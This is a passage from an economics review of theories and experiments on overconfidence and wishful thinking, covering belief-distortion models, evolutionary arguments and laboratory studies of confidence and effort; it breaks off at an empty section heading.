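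One remedy is to ask people what they believe. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite survey evidence that investors who expect higher stock returns hold more stocks. Another is to find choices that only a wishful thinker would make. Kovach (2020), in *Twisting the truth*, studies how owning one thing changes a person's choices among others. For example, a man who slightly prefers an electric car to a petrol car inherits shares in an oil company. It would still be wise to buy the electric car, because it would partly protect him if strict environmental rules hurt the company. But if the shares make him want to believe that such rules are unlikely, he may switch to the petrol car. Kovach proves that reversals of this kind, together with otherwise standard choices, are equivalent to overestimating the probability of states in which one's possessions do well.

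This answers the objection that wishful thinking can't be observed. It doesn't show that wishful thinkers hold the beliefs that make them happiest, which is the part of Brunnermeier and Parker's theory that matters for whether overconfidence benefits the person who has it.

### Choosing what to learn

If people get utility from how their beliefs feel, known as anticipatory utility, they should sometimes avoid bad news. In a 1998 study by Lerman and colleagues, 46% of people who had given blood for a genetic test of susceptibility to breast cancer declined to hear the result. In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) prove that the standard version of anticipatory utility explains much less of this kind of behavior than it appears to.

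They consider a patient who wants an accurate test when she is fairly sure she is healthy but avoids it when she is fairly sure she is ill. Suppose she thinks she has a 99% chance of being healthy and prefers a perfect test to any other. Another test would tell her she is healthy 69 times in 70 and otherwise leave her with a 30% chance of being healthy. The two tests differ only in that last case, where the perfect test tells her the truth. If she prefers the perfect test, she must prefer knowing the truth to being left at 30%. But then she should also want the perfect test if she starts at 30%, which contradicts the assumption that she avoids it when she is fairly sure she is ill.

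People with opposite hopes can also make the same choices. Let z be the probability a reader assigns to left-wing views being correct. One reader's pleasure in her belief is z², which rises with z, so she hopes the left is right. Another's is z² − 2z, which falls as z rises, so he hopes the left is wrong. Someone who reasons correctly can't expect a newspaper to move their belief in a particular direction, so the average of z after reading is the same as before. The −2z term therefore lowers the second reader's average pleasure by the same amount whichever paper he reads, and he ranks newspapers as she does.

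These results apply to theories in which people update their beliefs correctly and choose only their sources of information, such as Caplin and Leahy's 2001 theory. Eliaz and Spiegler still think that people avoid information out of fear. They also point out that the standard theory can describe someone who avoids information whatever she currently believes. Of the possible repairs, they favour dropping the assumption that people update correctly.

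Brunnermeier and Parker's theory still can't explain why anyone would refuse a test result, even though the people in it don't have correct beliefs. A person may be better off not knowing, because uncertainty leaves room for hope. But she thinks her hopeful beliefs are accurate, so she sees no danger in finding out. The present-biased scientist, by contrast, could refuse to ask her colleague because she foresaw the effect bad news would have on her.

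### Charging for departures from the evidence

Leahy warns that a careless theorist can justify any belief by saying that it makes someone happy. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that their theory is stricter, because it derives the bias from the decisions a person faces. It also rules out believing the impossible. For example, a woman can believe that she will win the lottery only if she has a ticket.

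The reply fails when no decision depends on the belief. A football fan who never bets loses nothing by being certain that her team will win, so the theory predicts that she will be certain. Brunnermeier and Parker call their model a "frictionless extreme" and acknowledge that a penalty for unrealistic beliefs could be added.

Caplin and Leahy's model of 2019 has such a penalty. A person chooses π̂ to maximize

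Σ π̂(s) u(s) − (1/θ) Σ π̂(s) ln[π̂(s)/π(s)]

The first sum is how good the future looks to her. The second, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far her belief is from what the evidence supports, and it is larger when experience would more easily expose the error. If θ is high, she can fool herself cheaply. Her best belief is

π̂(s) = π(s) e^(θu(s)) / Σ π(z) e^(θu(z))

where the sum runs over all states z. If a win is worth 1 to the fan, a loss is worth 0 and θ = 1, she multiplies the odds of a win by e, or about 2.7. If a win is worth 2, she multiplies them by about 7.4.

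| Chance of a win on the evidence | Belief if a win is worth 1 | Belief if a win is worth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

This is more believable than certainty, and it removes the divided self, since no part of the person uses the true probabilities to choose the best illusion. But Caplin and Leahy's person also ignores the harm her mistakes will do her later. The thought of betting on her team would make Brunnermeier and Parker's fan more careful, but it makes Caplin and Leahy's fan more hopeful because she would gain more from a win. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* also uses a direct penalty, and cites an experiment by Coutts (2019) that favours this kind of penalty over one that comes from bad decisions.

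Leahy uses the model to explain why people may deny a problem they can't escape. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that humans are causing global warming and that they aren't, and she supports measures against it. She gets 1 − x if they are, where x is harm that will occur whatever she does, and 0 if they aren't. With θ = 1 and x = 0, she puts the chance that humans are responsible at 73%, because that would justify her choice. With x = 2, she puts it at 27%. The harm is the same whichever policy she supports, so it gives her no reason to change her mind about the science or the policy.

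Other penalties produce different patterns of optimism. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) covers a family of penalties, all of which lead people to shift probability towards the states they prefer. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024), the penalty is all or nothing, and people judge an option by the upper part of its range of outcomes or, in the extreme case, only by its best outcome.

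Some of Leahy's worry returns here, because a theorist can choose both the form and the size of the penalty. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, found that the same stock analysts react too little to news when they forecast a company's earnings and too much when they forecast its investment spending. They explain both errors with a single parameter, the penalty for distortion, which is high for earnings and low for investment. Because this parameter can produce either error, fitting both isn't very strong evidence for the explanation. The prediction that analysts will overreact more at longer horizons is a better test, since it could have proved wrong.

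### Wishful thinking that benefits nobody

Mayraz reaches almost the same formula without assuming that anyone enjoys her beliefs or chooses them. If event B would give a person b and event A would give her a, then

ln[π̂(B)/π̂(A)] = ln[π(B)/π(A)] + ψ(b − a)

With ψ in place of θ, this gives exactly the fan's numbers. But ψ is just a fact about the person, and it can be negative, which makes her a pessimist. Pessimists are hard to explain with theories in which people choose pleasant beliefs, since few people would choose to be gloomy.

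A person's plans and beliefs can now reinforce each other. Suppose a picnic is worth 1 in sunshine and −1 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and the chance of sun is 0.4. If an optimist with ψ = 1 plans to stay at home, she has no stake in the weather, so she puts the chance of sun at 0.4 and is content to stay. If she plans to go, she puts it at 0.83 and is content to go. Now suppose the chance of sun is 0.6 and the person is a pessimist with ψ = −1. If she plans to stay at home, she puts the chance of sun at 0.6 and would rather go. If she plans to go, she puts it at 0.17 and would rather stay. Neither plan is stable, and Mayraz connects this with the difficulty depressed people have in making decisions.

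The formula also implies that harsher punishment can encourage crime. Suppose an optimist with ψ = 1 values getting away with a theft at 1 and has an even chance of being caught. If the punishment is worth −1 to him, he puts his chance of being caught at 12% and values the theft at 0.76. If it is worth −3, being caught is so unpleasant to think about that he puts the chance at 2% and values the theft at 0.93.

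The thief's bias does not benefit him by any standard in Mayraz's model, which leaves out the pleasure of anticipation. Brunnermeier and Parker would count that pleasure as part of his well-being. Both theories imply that people believe what they would like to be true, so evidence that they do is not enough to show that overconfidence benefits them.

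## How the three explanations differ and whether selection would favour them

All three explanations allow people to overestimate their chances, so finding that people do so can't show which explanation is right. They differ on when people are overconfident and for how long. In the table, the willpower model is Bénabou and Tirole's, the performance model is Compte and Postlewaite's, and the anticipation model is Brunnermeier and Parker's.

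| | Willpower model | Performance model | Anticipation model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption that fails | The decision criterion matches welfare | Beliefs don't affect the odds | Beliefs matter only through choices |
| Is the average person overconfident? | No, unless people are partly naive about their own memories | Yes | Yes, about their own prospects |
| Does the bias survive long experience? | No, if experience reveals ability precisely | Yes | Yes |
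| What do higher stakes do? | The ideal belief stays the same, but forgetting bad news is worth more effort | Nothing, unless they make people more nervous | Reduce the bias if mistakes become costlier, increase it if there is more to hope for |
| What if ability and effort are substitutes? | Underrating one's ability helps | Confidence still steadies the nerves | Optimism is still pleasant |
| What would remove the need for the bias? | A way to commit oneself to the work | Staying calm whatever one expects | Having nothing to look forward to, as when results come at once |

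In the anticipation model, doubling every gain and loss leaves beliefs unchanged, because the pleasure of hoping doubles along with the harm from mistakes. Beliefs become more accurate only if mistakes become more harmful and the hoped-for outcome gets no better. In the performance model, higher stakes could increase the best amount of overconfidence, since fear of failure tends to be worst when a lot depends on the result.

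Compte and Postlewaite conclude that in the willpower model, managing one's confidence has only temporary effects, because people who allow for their own forgetting eventually learn their true ability. This limit may matter less than it seems, since Bénabou and Tirole note that people's abilities change with age and their goals and surroundings change over a career, so they always have something new to be unsure about.

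### Weak willpower in one line

Compte and Postlewaite also show how close the willpower model is to their own. Suppose confidence has no effect on the lawyer's performance, so her true chance of winning is ρ whatever she remembers. She still dismisses a share γ of her losses, which gives her a remembered win rate of ψ, and she takes that rate at face value as her forecast p. But she now lacks the will to take on some worthwhile cases, and accepts one only if

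p > βc, with β above 1

This β is the inverse of the one used so far. Earlier, present bias multiplied the reward by a number such as 0.75. Here it multiplies the cost by 1/0.75, or 4/3, which leads to the same choices.

If g(c) is the density of the cost, her average payoff is

w = ∫ (ρ − c) g(c) dc, for c from 0 to ψ/β

and a little more bias changes it by

dw/dγ = (ρ − ψ/β) × g(ψ/β) × (1/β) × dψ/dγ

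With an accurate record, ψ equals ρ, so the first factor is ρ − ρ/β. This and the other factors are positive, so some bias is better than none. Her payoff rises until ψ = βρ. If ρ = 0.6 and β = 4/3, she should remember winning 80% of her cases, which requires her to dismiss five of every eight losses. She then takes every case that costs up to 0.6, just as the scientist did when she believed her chance was 0.8 and it was really 0.6.

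This lawyer has weak willpower, but she is overconfident on average and stays that way because she never allows for the losses she has dismissed. The "no" answers in the willpower column therefore come from Bénabou and Tirole's assumption that people understand their own memories. Evidence that overconfidence lasts for decades would count against this assumption, not against the idea that confidence offsets weak willpower.

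### Laziness and overconfidence as a stable pair

None of the three models explains why people would have the feature that makes overconfidence useful. If natural selection could offset weak willpower with overconfidence, it could presumably have produced stronger willpower instead.

The explanation in *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection* (Waldman, 1994) depends on sexual reproduction. People in the model inherit both how much they dislike effort and how they judge their own ability. Those who didn't dislike effort and judged their ability correctly would have the most offspring. But a population of people who dislike effort and overestimate their ability can persist, because anyone with only one of these two traits would have fewer offspring than the rest.

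Suppose people apply the lawyer's rule to tasks with a 0.6 chance of success and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their number of surviving offspring is proportional to their average payoff. Lazy people weigh the cost of effort a third more heavily than its effect on their reproduction warrants. Overconfident people put their chance of success at 0.7. The table scales the numbers of offspring so that the highest is 100.

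| | Accurate belief (0.6) | Overconfident belief (0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not lazy | 100 | 97.2 |
| Lazy | 93.8 | 98.4 |

People leave the most offspring if they take on tasks that cost up to 0.6. Lazy, overconfident people come fairly close, taking on tasks that cost up to 0.525. Removing only their laziness would raise that limit to 0.7, and removing only their overconfidence would lower it to 0.45. Either change would leave them with fewer offspring.

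Now suppose a few people with neither flaw are born into this population. Nearly all of them have children with lazy, overconfident partners. Each child is equally likely to get each trait from either parent, so only one in four inherits neither flaw. The group's share of the population therefore falls by about half each generation, even though its members have the most offspring. If children copied both traits from the same parent, that share would instead grow by 1.6% per generation, and the group would eventually take over.

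*Evolution and Sub-Optimal Behaviour* (Dobbs and Molho, 2002) gives exact conditions for such a pair of flaws to persist. In this model, as in Waldman's, the mother's traits determine the number of children. With two traits and random mating, the flawed type must have more offspring than each type that differs from it in one trait, and more than a third as many as the best type. The second condition is very easy to meet, so a population can remain far below the best possible result. In one example with three traits, a type with only 70% as many offspring as the best type is stable.

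Dobbs and Molho also find that flawed types persist less easily when people tend to mate with their own type. In the example above, however, people with neither flaw could spread only if they chose each other about 97% of the time.

Waldman's argument fits the willpower model, where someone who overcame her present bias but kept her inflated belief would do worse than before. It doesn't fit the performance model. The nervous lawyer's payoff was 0.152 with the best bias, which was to dismiss 27% of her losses. If she kept that bias but stopped being nervous, her payoff would rise to 0.177. Steady nerves would therefore spread even in a population with flattering memories, and the flattering memories would then become harmful. Overconfidence can last in the performance model only if something prevents steadier nerves from evolving.

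### When biases can take any size

In the example, people can estimate their chance of success only as 0.6 or 0.7. If they could hold any estimate, lazy people who estimated 0.8 would replace those who estimated 0.7, and they would have exactly as many offspring as people who are neither lazy nor overconfident.

Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2017), in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, study a similar case with a different pair of biases. The endowment effect makes people overvalue what they own, so they trade too little. With the winner's curse, people forget that a partner who is eager to trade probably has poor goods, so they trade too much. A population fairly quickly reaches some pair of biases that roughly offset each other.

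However, if the biases also do harm in situations where they don't offset each other, only people with neither bias are safe from being replaced. Someone with a slightly smaller bias makes a first-order gain in those situations and suffers only a second-order loss from the mismatch between her two biases. Over many generations, both biases shrink towards zero, though very slowly if those situations are rare.

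So when biases can take any size, laziness and overconfidence would probably last a long time but not forever. Frenkel and colleagues add that the argument doesn't depend on genes. A young worker who copies her attitude to effort from one mentor and her confidence from another is in much the same position as a child with two parents.

Ely (2011), in *Kludged*, is more pessimistic about evolution. In his model, improvements tend to be patches that compensate for a design flaw without removing it. As patches accumulate, behaviour can stay suboptimal forever, even if large innovations keep appearing. Overconfidence that offsets laziness would be such a patch. These models show only that selection could have produced this pair of traits.

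### Doubts about built-in optimism

Bénabou and Tirole's doubts about inborn optimism count against the simplest version of Waldman's account, in which overconfidence is a fixed trait. A fixed trait can't explain why confidence varies so much, or why many people have too little of it, with depression as the extreme case. The same person may be overconfident at one time and full of doubt at another. Bénabou and Tirole also suspect that surveys miss much of this self-doubt, because people admit it only to a therapist or a close friend.

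A fixed bias would also do harm in some situations. The lazy student who could pass her exam without studying needed to underrate her ability, and inborn overconfidence would have made her study even less. People could avoid this problem if they instead inherited present bias and some influence over what they remember, because they could then become overconfident about a grant application and pessimistic about an exam. Bénabou and Tirole's objections don't apply to this possibility, which is close to their own theory.

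Some misplaced confidence may need no evolutionary explanation. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) shows that people who learn rationally about their abilities can end up with too much or too little confidence on average when ability and effort are complements. Someone who is too confident works hard and soon gets evidence of her error, while someone who has lost confidence does little and so gets little evidence that she is better than she thinks. People therefore end up underconfident on average if extra effort doesn't make results more variable. If it makes them variable enough, people end up overconfident on average, because luck then obscures what they would have learned from working hard.

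### Offspring, wealth and feeling good

A bias that gives people more offspring can still make them worse off by their own standard. The lazy people in the example dislike effort, so each cost feels a third higher to them. Measured with those felt costs, their average payoff falls from 0.135 with an accurate belief to 0.131 with a belief of 0.7, while their offspring rise from 93.8 to 98.4. Their payoff falls because they work harder than they would choose to if they knew the truth.

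In the anticipation model, the conflict is reversed. Exaggerating her chances raises the lawyer's well-being but worsens her results. If offspring or wealth depends on results alone, selection works against her optimism.

Claims about the benefits of optimism often cover both standards at once. The philosopher Jefferson notes that the psychologist Shelley Taylor and many others credit unrealistic optimism with making people feel better and more capable. The two claims need separate evidence, because in the anticipation model optimism can make people feel better without making them more capable.

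Bénabou and Tirole mention one way in which a taste for flattering beliefs might have evolved even though it harms the individual. Overconfident people may explore, forage and fight more than is worthwhile for themselves, and the species may benefit. This argument is weak as it stands, because more cautious members would share the benefits without taking the risks, and so would tend to leave more offspring.

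### Would accurate people drive out the optimists?

Brunnermeier and Parker consider the worry that people with accurate beliefs would drive their optimists to extinction, and they give three replies.

They point out that their optimists are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, because the optimism responds to the cost of mistakes. If a bookmaker kept making his bets worse, these optimists would eventually stop taking them. But people can fall behind without being exploited to the limit. In the market example, short sellers bet 67% of their wealth against an asset that was slightly underpriced. If the same market opened every year at the same price and nobody changed sides, a typical short seller's wealth would shrink by about 3.4% a year, and half of it would be gone after twenty years. Her beliefs already reflect this loss, which she accepts because her well-being gives hope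 as much weight as results.

Real optimism may not respond to costs in this way either. The subjects in *Testing models of belief bias* (Coutts, 2019) were optimistic, and when offered more money for accuracy, they reported even higher probabilities, in many cases further from the truth. Coutts concludes that theories of this kind fail to explain how beliefs respond to financial incentives.

Brunnermeier and Parker's second reply is that many economic environments favour people who take more risk. The buyers in the market example give this some support. Equally cautious investors with accurate beliefs would put about 4% of their wealth into the asset, but wealth grows fastest in the long run at about 11%. Optimism acts as a compensating bias for this caution and leads the buyers to put in 19%. That is too much, but their wealth still grows about as fast as it would with accurate beliefs,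 and with milder optimism it would grow faster.

However, the short sellers also take more risk than investors with accurate beliefs, and this hurts them because the asset they bet against earns more on average than the safe one. Taking more risk helps people survive only if those risks earn more on average. In the anticipation model, people choose beliefs for well-being, so nothing ensures that their optimism leads them to take the right risks or the right amount of risk.

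The last reply is that happiness has a biological link to better health. If hope improves health, it also improves results, much as confidence does in the performance model, and a small amount of it can be beneficial for the same reason. But the lawyer loses 4% of her actual payoff by raising her belief from 0.5 to 0.6, so better health would have to make up at least that much. Better health might justify such mild optimism, but it is very unlikely to justify the certainty that is best for her in the anticipation model, since she earns nothing on average when certain. The reply also assumes that unfounded happiness improves health and that later disappointments don't undo the benefit.

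## Whether raising confidence makes people work harder or do better

People who work hard may be confident because their work has gone well, so a link between confidence and effort doesn't show which causes which. Experimenters can find out by changing people's confidence and watching what they do next. There are three separate questions. Does more confidence make people work harder? Does it make them more successful at the same level of effort, as Compte and Postlewaite's model requires? And does it leave them better off overall, given the extra effort and any bad choices it leads to?

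### Telling overconfident people the truth

Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, studied whether raising confidence makes people work harder, using 180 people in Bonn, mostly students. On each of 20 screens, participants had 55 seconds to drag 11 sliders to the exact middle of a scale. They earned 5 cents for each correct slider. The screen didn't show a slider's position in numbers, so they had to judge by eye and couldn't tell how well they were doing. On average they placed about 39 of the 220 sliders correctly but believed they had placed about 108. Even after allowing for luck in the scores, Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch classified 166 of the 176 people in their analysis as overconfident.

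A random half of the participants then learned their true scores. Everyone did the task again for the same pay, but could now stop after any screen and leave the laboratory sooner. The table covers the overconfident participants.

| | Learned their score | Did not learn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed share correct, first round | 51% | 50% |
| True share correct, first round | 18% | 18% |
| Believed share correct, second round | 23% | 50% |
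| True share correct, second round | 15% | 16% |
| Screens completed in the second round | 13 | 16 |

Learning their true scores made people much more accurate about themselves and reduced their effort by about 19%. Because the people who learned their scores were chosen at random, this is good evidence that the information caused the drop. The drop also counts against the idea that people work until they reach a fixed target, as some taxi drivers seem to do with their daily earnings. People with a target would have worked longer after finding out how little they were earning.

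It is less clear that the change in belief explains the whole effect, because the disappointment of bad news could also affect how long people work. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch report that, among people with the same belief about their accuracy, those who had received the information worked about as much as those who hadn't. But they measured this belief after the second round, so it may partly reflect the work people had already done.

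The extra effort earned very little. Uninformed participants expected about 28 cents from each screen and got about 9. Their three additional screens earned them about 26 cents for nearly three minutes of work, although they expected more than 80. If knowing this would have made them stop sooner, they worked too much by the usual standard. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch reach the same conclusion from their basic model, but add that the extra effort could still be beneficial in a richer setting such as Bénabou and Tirole's.

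### More confidence, the same effort and worse choices

Confidence can also change which work people take on. Barron and Gravert (2019), in *Confidence and Career Choices*, gave 100 people in a Berlin laboratory one of two versions of a 12-puzzle reasoning test. Eight puzzles were the same in both versions, and the other four were easier in one. Each participant competed only against nine people who took the same version, so taking the easier one didn't improve anyone's chance of finishing in the top half. The true average chance was 50% in both groups, but people who took the easier version put their own chance at 84% on average, and those who took the harder version put it at 63%.

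Participants then spent ten two-minute rounds moving sliders. After the first round they could choose how to be paid. One option was a fixed rate, which rose over the rounds from €0.15 to €0.80 per 20 sliders. The other paid €1 per 20 sliders to anyone who had finished in the top half of the reasoning test and nothing to anyone else.

People who had taken the easy test chose the second option about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. Among those who were really in the bottom half, average earnings fell by about 40%, from €3.47 to €2.11. The top half's average rose only from €11.07 to €11.27, because most of them were already confident enough to choose correctly. Overall, average earnings fell from €7.27 to €6.69, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

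Both groups worked equally hard, completing about 12.2 sliders a minute. This is only weak evidence against the idea that confidence motivates people, because effort in this experiment didn't respond to money either. In the first round, when everyone had to work for the pay that depended on ability, people who were sure they would earn nothing worked about as hard as people who were sure they would earn the full rate. Barron and Gravert suggest that participants wanted to do well for its own sake and had too little time for differences to appear. Participants who lost interest could leave early in Bonn, but in Berlin they had to stay, although they could look at their phones.

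The Berlin experiment therefore provides little evidence on the first question but a good deal on the third. It isolates the harm from bad choices, which is tiny only if the error is small and beliefs are otherwise accurate. But even the participants who took the hard test overrated their chances by 13 percentage points on average, so the easy test made an existing error larger.

Grade inflation might have a similar effect outside the laboratory, if students who all get high marks each conclude that they are better than their classmates. In a later version of the paper, Barron and Gravert (2020) suggest more generally that the way schools test knowledge may affect which jobs people choose.

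### Knowing a lot and learning fast

Whether confidence increases effort also depends on what people are confident about. Fischer and Sliwka (2018), in *Confidence in Knowledge or Confidence in the Ability to Learn*, had 645 university students in Cologne prepare for a geography test. The students first took a knowledge test, in which they ranked cities by population, and a memory test, in which they memorized made-up codes for cities. They then received both scores, each with a random number between −2 and +2 added. They knew this but didn't know the numbers, so chance made some of them more confident than others without any deception.

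As intended, one extra point of luck in the memory score raised a student's estimate of her standing by 7.6 percentile ranks, and one extra point of luck in the knowledge score raised it by 5.9.

Each student could then spend up to €3 on population figures and had 15 minutes to memorize them, with cartoons available as a distraction. Students won €10 if their final test score beat those of half of the comparable students in the session.

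Students who were more confident in their ability to learn bought more information, however much they already knew. Confidence in their existing knowledge made students with below-average knowledge buy more and those with above-average knowledge buy less.

The prize explains this difference. Suppose a student's score is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 marks, and consider what one more mark would do for her chance of winning:

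| She expects to | Chance of winning now | Chance with one more mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss by 4 marks | 2% | 7% |
| Miss by 1 mark | 31% | 50% |
| Win by 4 marks | 98% | 99% |

Studying is most useful to someone close to the cutoff. Becoming more confident in her knowledge therefore encourages a weak student to study, because she thinks she is getting closer to the cutoff, but discourages a strong student, who thinks she is already safely past it. Confidence likewise discouraged the student in the willpower model who would have passed her exam without studying, and pessimism helped her by making studying seem more useful.

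Results on the final test mostly followed effort. More confidence in their learning ability helped students with below-average knowledge rank higher and win more often. It didn't help those with above-average knowledge, even though they also bought more information. More confidence in their knowledge helped weak students and hurt strong ones.

These results don't answer the second question, because the students who did better had also prepared more. On the third question, a weak student who won because she was more confident gained €10 and spent at most €3. But only half of the students could win, so her win meant that another student lost.

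Fischer and Sliwka also describe earlier studies of feedback, whose results conflict. Azmat and Iriberri (2010) found that high school students got grades about 5% higher when they repeatedly learned their class average as well as their own grade. In a later study by Azmat and colleagues, college students who learned how they ranked did worse for the first six months. They had expected to rank lower. In a laboratory study by Kuhnen and Tymula (2012), people likewise did less after learning that they ranked higher than expected, and more after learning that they ranked lower.

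This is the opposite of what happened in Bonn, where bad news reduced effort. The most likely explanation is that people had different goals. In Bonn every correct slider earned money, so people who learned they were bad at the task had less reason to continue. Someone who wants to reach a particular rank can relax if she learns she is already there, but has to try harder if she learns she isn't. Telling people they are good at something will probably motivate them when they are paid for each success, but may discourage them when they are aiming for a rank.

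### When a teammate gets the benefit

Confidence may be more useful in teams, because people who share the proceeds of their work have too little reason to work hard. Suppose two partners split their revenue equally, and each can make an effort that costs him 50 and brings in 80. His share of the 80 would be 40, so he doesn't make the effort. If one partner overrates his ability and expects to bring in 110, he expects his share to be 55 and makes the effort. He loses 10 and his partner gains 40. If both partners make this mistake, each ends up 30 better off.

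Gervais and Goldstein (2007) developed a theory along these lines, and Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, tested it with 240 people in Lausanne. Participants took either an easy or a hard general knowledge quiz. Their rank among 12 people who took the same quiz, which they never learned, determined how much their later work was worth. They then worked in pairs over eight periods, clicking to move a tray and catch falling balls. Each click cost the participant 50 tokens, and the pair split the revenue.

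People who took the easy quiz overrated their rank by 1.2 places on average, while those who took the hard quiz underrated theirs by about half a place. The easy-quiz group clicked 24.4 times per period and the hard-quiz group 20.1 times, so the more confident group put in 21% more effort. This agrees with the Bonn result, but here the experimenters raised confidence instead of correcting it.

The effect on results was much smaller. The more confident group caught 4.8% more balls, earned 6.4% more revenue and took home 4.0% more after the cost of clicking. Each of these differences could be due to chance. Presumably most people catch the nearby balls anyway, and the extra clicks go towards balls that are further away and less worth catching.

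An easy quiz might also put people in a good mood. To check this, Bruhin and colleagues gave the same quizzes to other participants and told them their true ability before the team task. The easy quiz then raised effort by 8.5%, which is not statistically different from zero. Mood is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it may well explain part of it, since 8.5% is two-fifths of the original difference.

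Comparing individuals, Bruhin and colleagues found that a person earned more if his teammate was overconfident. His own overconfidence seemed to raise his earnings when it was mild and lower them when it was large, but this relationship is no longer statistically significant once they control for people's preferences and background. The theory also gives reason to doubt it, because an overconfident person should benefit from his own mistake only if it leads his teammate to work harder. Teammates in the experiment could see each other's true and believed ability, but they showed no sign of responding to each other's overconfidence. His extra effort should therefore have benefited only his teammate.

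### Explaining away disappointing results

Participants in these experiments learned little or nothing about how much their effort achieved. Outside the laboratory, people see their results and have to explain them, and overconfidence can then make them work less hard.

Suppose a saleswoman's monthly sales depend on her talent and on how many days she spends visiting customers. Her talent brings in 5 sales a month and each day of visits brings in 3, but she thinks her talent brings in 8. In a month with two days of visits, she makes 11 sales. She credits 8 of them to her talent and 3 to the visits, so she concludes that a day of visits brings in 1.5. The next month she makes fewer visits, although they bring in twice as much as she thinks.

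*Misguided Effort* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made this kind of mistake. Their first earnings depended on both their ability and outside conditions they didn't know. UniDistance Suisse's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* describes the study as a large experiment in a simulated labour market. According to that description, overconfident participants blamed poor early results on low returns to effort and then worked less. Underconfident participants made the opposite mistake.

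Overconfidence may get a person with weak willpower started, but if the results disappoint her and she blames the task instead of herself, she may come to believe that effort achieves less than it does. The uninformed people in Bonn kept working partly because nothing showed them how badly they were doing. Overconfidence may therefore motivate people most at the start of a project, or in work where feedback is slow.

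### Success at the same level of effort

A widely cited 2007 study of children seemed to show that confidence improves performance, as it does for Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer. For each of several word lists, children predicted how many words they would remember, then studied the list and recalled it. From one list to the next, the most overconfident children improved more, or declined less, than the others.

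Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, traced this result to how the earlier researchers had sorted the children. Those researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting a child's first score from her prediction, then used the same first score to measure how much she improved.

Regression to the mean can make overconfidence seem to improve performance. For example, two children might usually remember 5 words and both predict 8. On the first list, one is unlucky and remembers 3, while the other is lucky and remembers 7, so the first counts as overconfident by 5 words and the second by only 1. On the next list both remember 5. The more overconfident child has improved by 2 words and the other has got worse by 2, though confidence had no effect on either of them.

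The researchers showed that this problem was enough to explain the finding. They first repeated the original study with 30 children aged 6 to 8 and got the same pattern. The overconfident group had started with lower scores, and the two groups did equally well later. The researchers then simulated data for 1,000 children whose confidence had no effect on learning, and the old method of analysis still showed an advantage for the overconfident.

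Finally, they manipulated children's confidence directly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All* describes how 64 children wore a device that supposedly measured their memory from brain activity. The researchers told half of them, chosen at random, that their memory was excellent and the other half that it was poor. The feedback affected the children's confidence but not how their recall changed over the task. When the researchers sorted the same children by the 2007 method, the apparent advantage reappeared.

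This is the most direct test of the second question among these studies, and it found no benefit. Scores should have risen if confidence had made the children try harder or remember more with the same effort. However, a simple comparison of two groups of 32 is likely to detect a difference only if it is fairly large, around 0.7 standard deviations. The result makes a large benefit unlikely for children learning word lists, but it doesn't rule out a small one, which would be enough to make some overconfidence worthwhile in Compte and Postlewaite's model.

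The Bonn experiment provides an indirect estimate for adults. In the second round, people who thought they were placing 50% of the sliders correctly got 16% right, and people who thought they were placing 23% correctly got 15% right. Accuracy fell by 3 points among people who had learned their score and by 2 points among the others, which is hardly a difference. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch nevertheless conclude that learning the score also harmed the quality of people's work, because only the first drop was significant.

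If confidence caused the whole 1-point gap, a 27-point rise in a person's belief raised her success rate by 1 point, a slope of about 0.04, compared with 0.12 in the lawyer example. At 0.04, the formula from that example implies that the best bias would raise her payoff by less than 0.2%. This is only a rough guide, because the figures are rounded and the slider task makes few people nervous. A better test would randomly change people's confidence before a task that makes them nervous, such as a speech or a penalty kick, and give everyone the same time to prepare.

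### Who should benefit most from confidence

Bénabou and Tirole's theory implies that overconfidence benefits people with present bias and harms people without it. The experiments in Bonn, Berlin, Cologne and Lausanne can't confirm this, because none of them measured present bias. More confidence should increase effort even in people without present bias whenever ability raises the return on effort, so the results from Bonn and Lausanne aren't evidence for Bénabou and Tirole's theory over ordinary economics.

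Measuring only present bias and effort wouldn't be enough. In the earlier example, a person's true chance of success is 0.6, and the cost of a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens if her belief about her chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

| Present bias (β) | Additional tasks she takes on | Change in her average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (none) | 10% of those on offer | −0.005 |
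| 0.75 | 7.5% | +0.008 |
| 0.6 | 6% | +0.013 |

People with the strongest present bias benefit most, but they increase their effort least, because they give less weight to the reward that now looks more likely. Researchers who expected these people to increase their effort most could wrongly reject the theory.

Participants in Bonn also got their money as soon as they finished, so a preference for the present gave them little reason to stop early. A better test would pay people weeks after they do the work.

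It would also need a standard for how much work is right. Researchers could tell some people their true scores a week in advance and ask how many screens they would like to complete on the day. Their answers would show how much work informed people want to do when both the work and the pay are still in the future. If the willpower theory is right, present-biased people who know their true scores should complete fewer screens than this on the day, and those who are still mildly overconfident should come closer to that number.

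## Whether people bend their beliefs when it would serve them

Someone who would benefit from overconfidence still has to acquire it and keep it as results come in, and the theories differ on how she does this. Bénabou and Tirole's scientist understands a bad report when she reads it but later forgets it, whereas Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker misjudges the evidence from the start. Experimenters have looked for both kinds of bias, and for people who avoid the evidence altogether.

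### Good news and bad news

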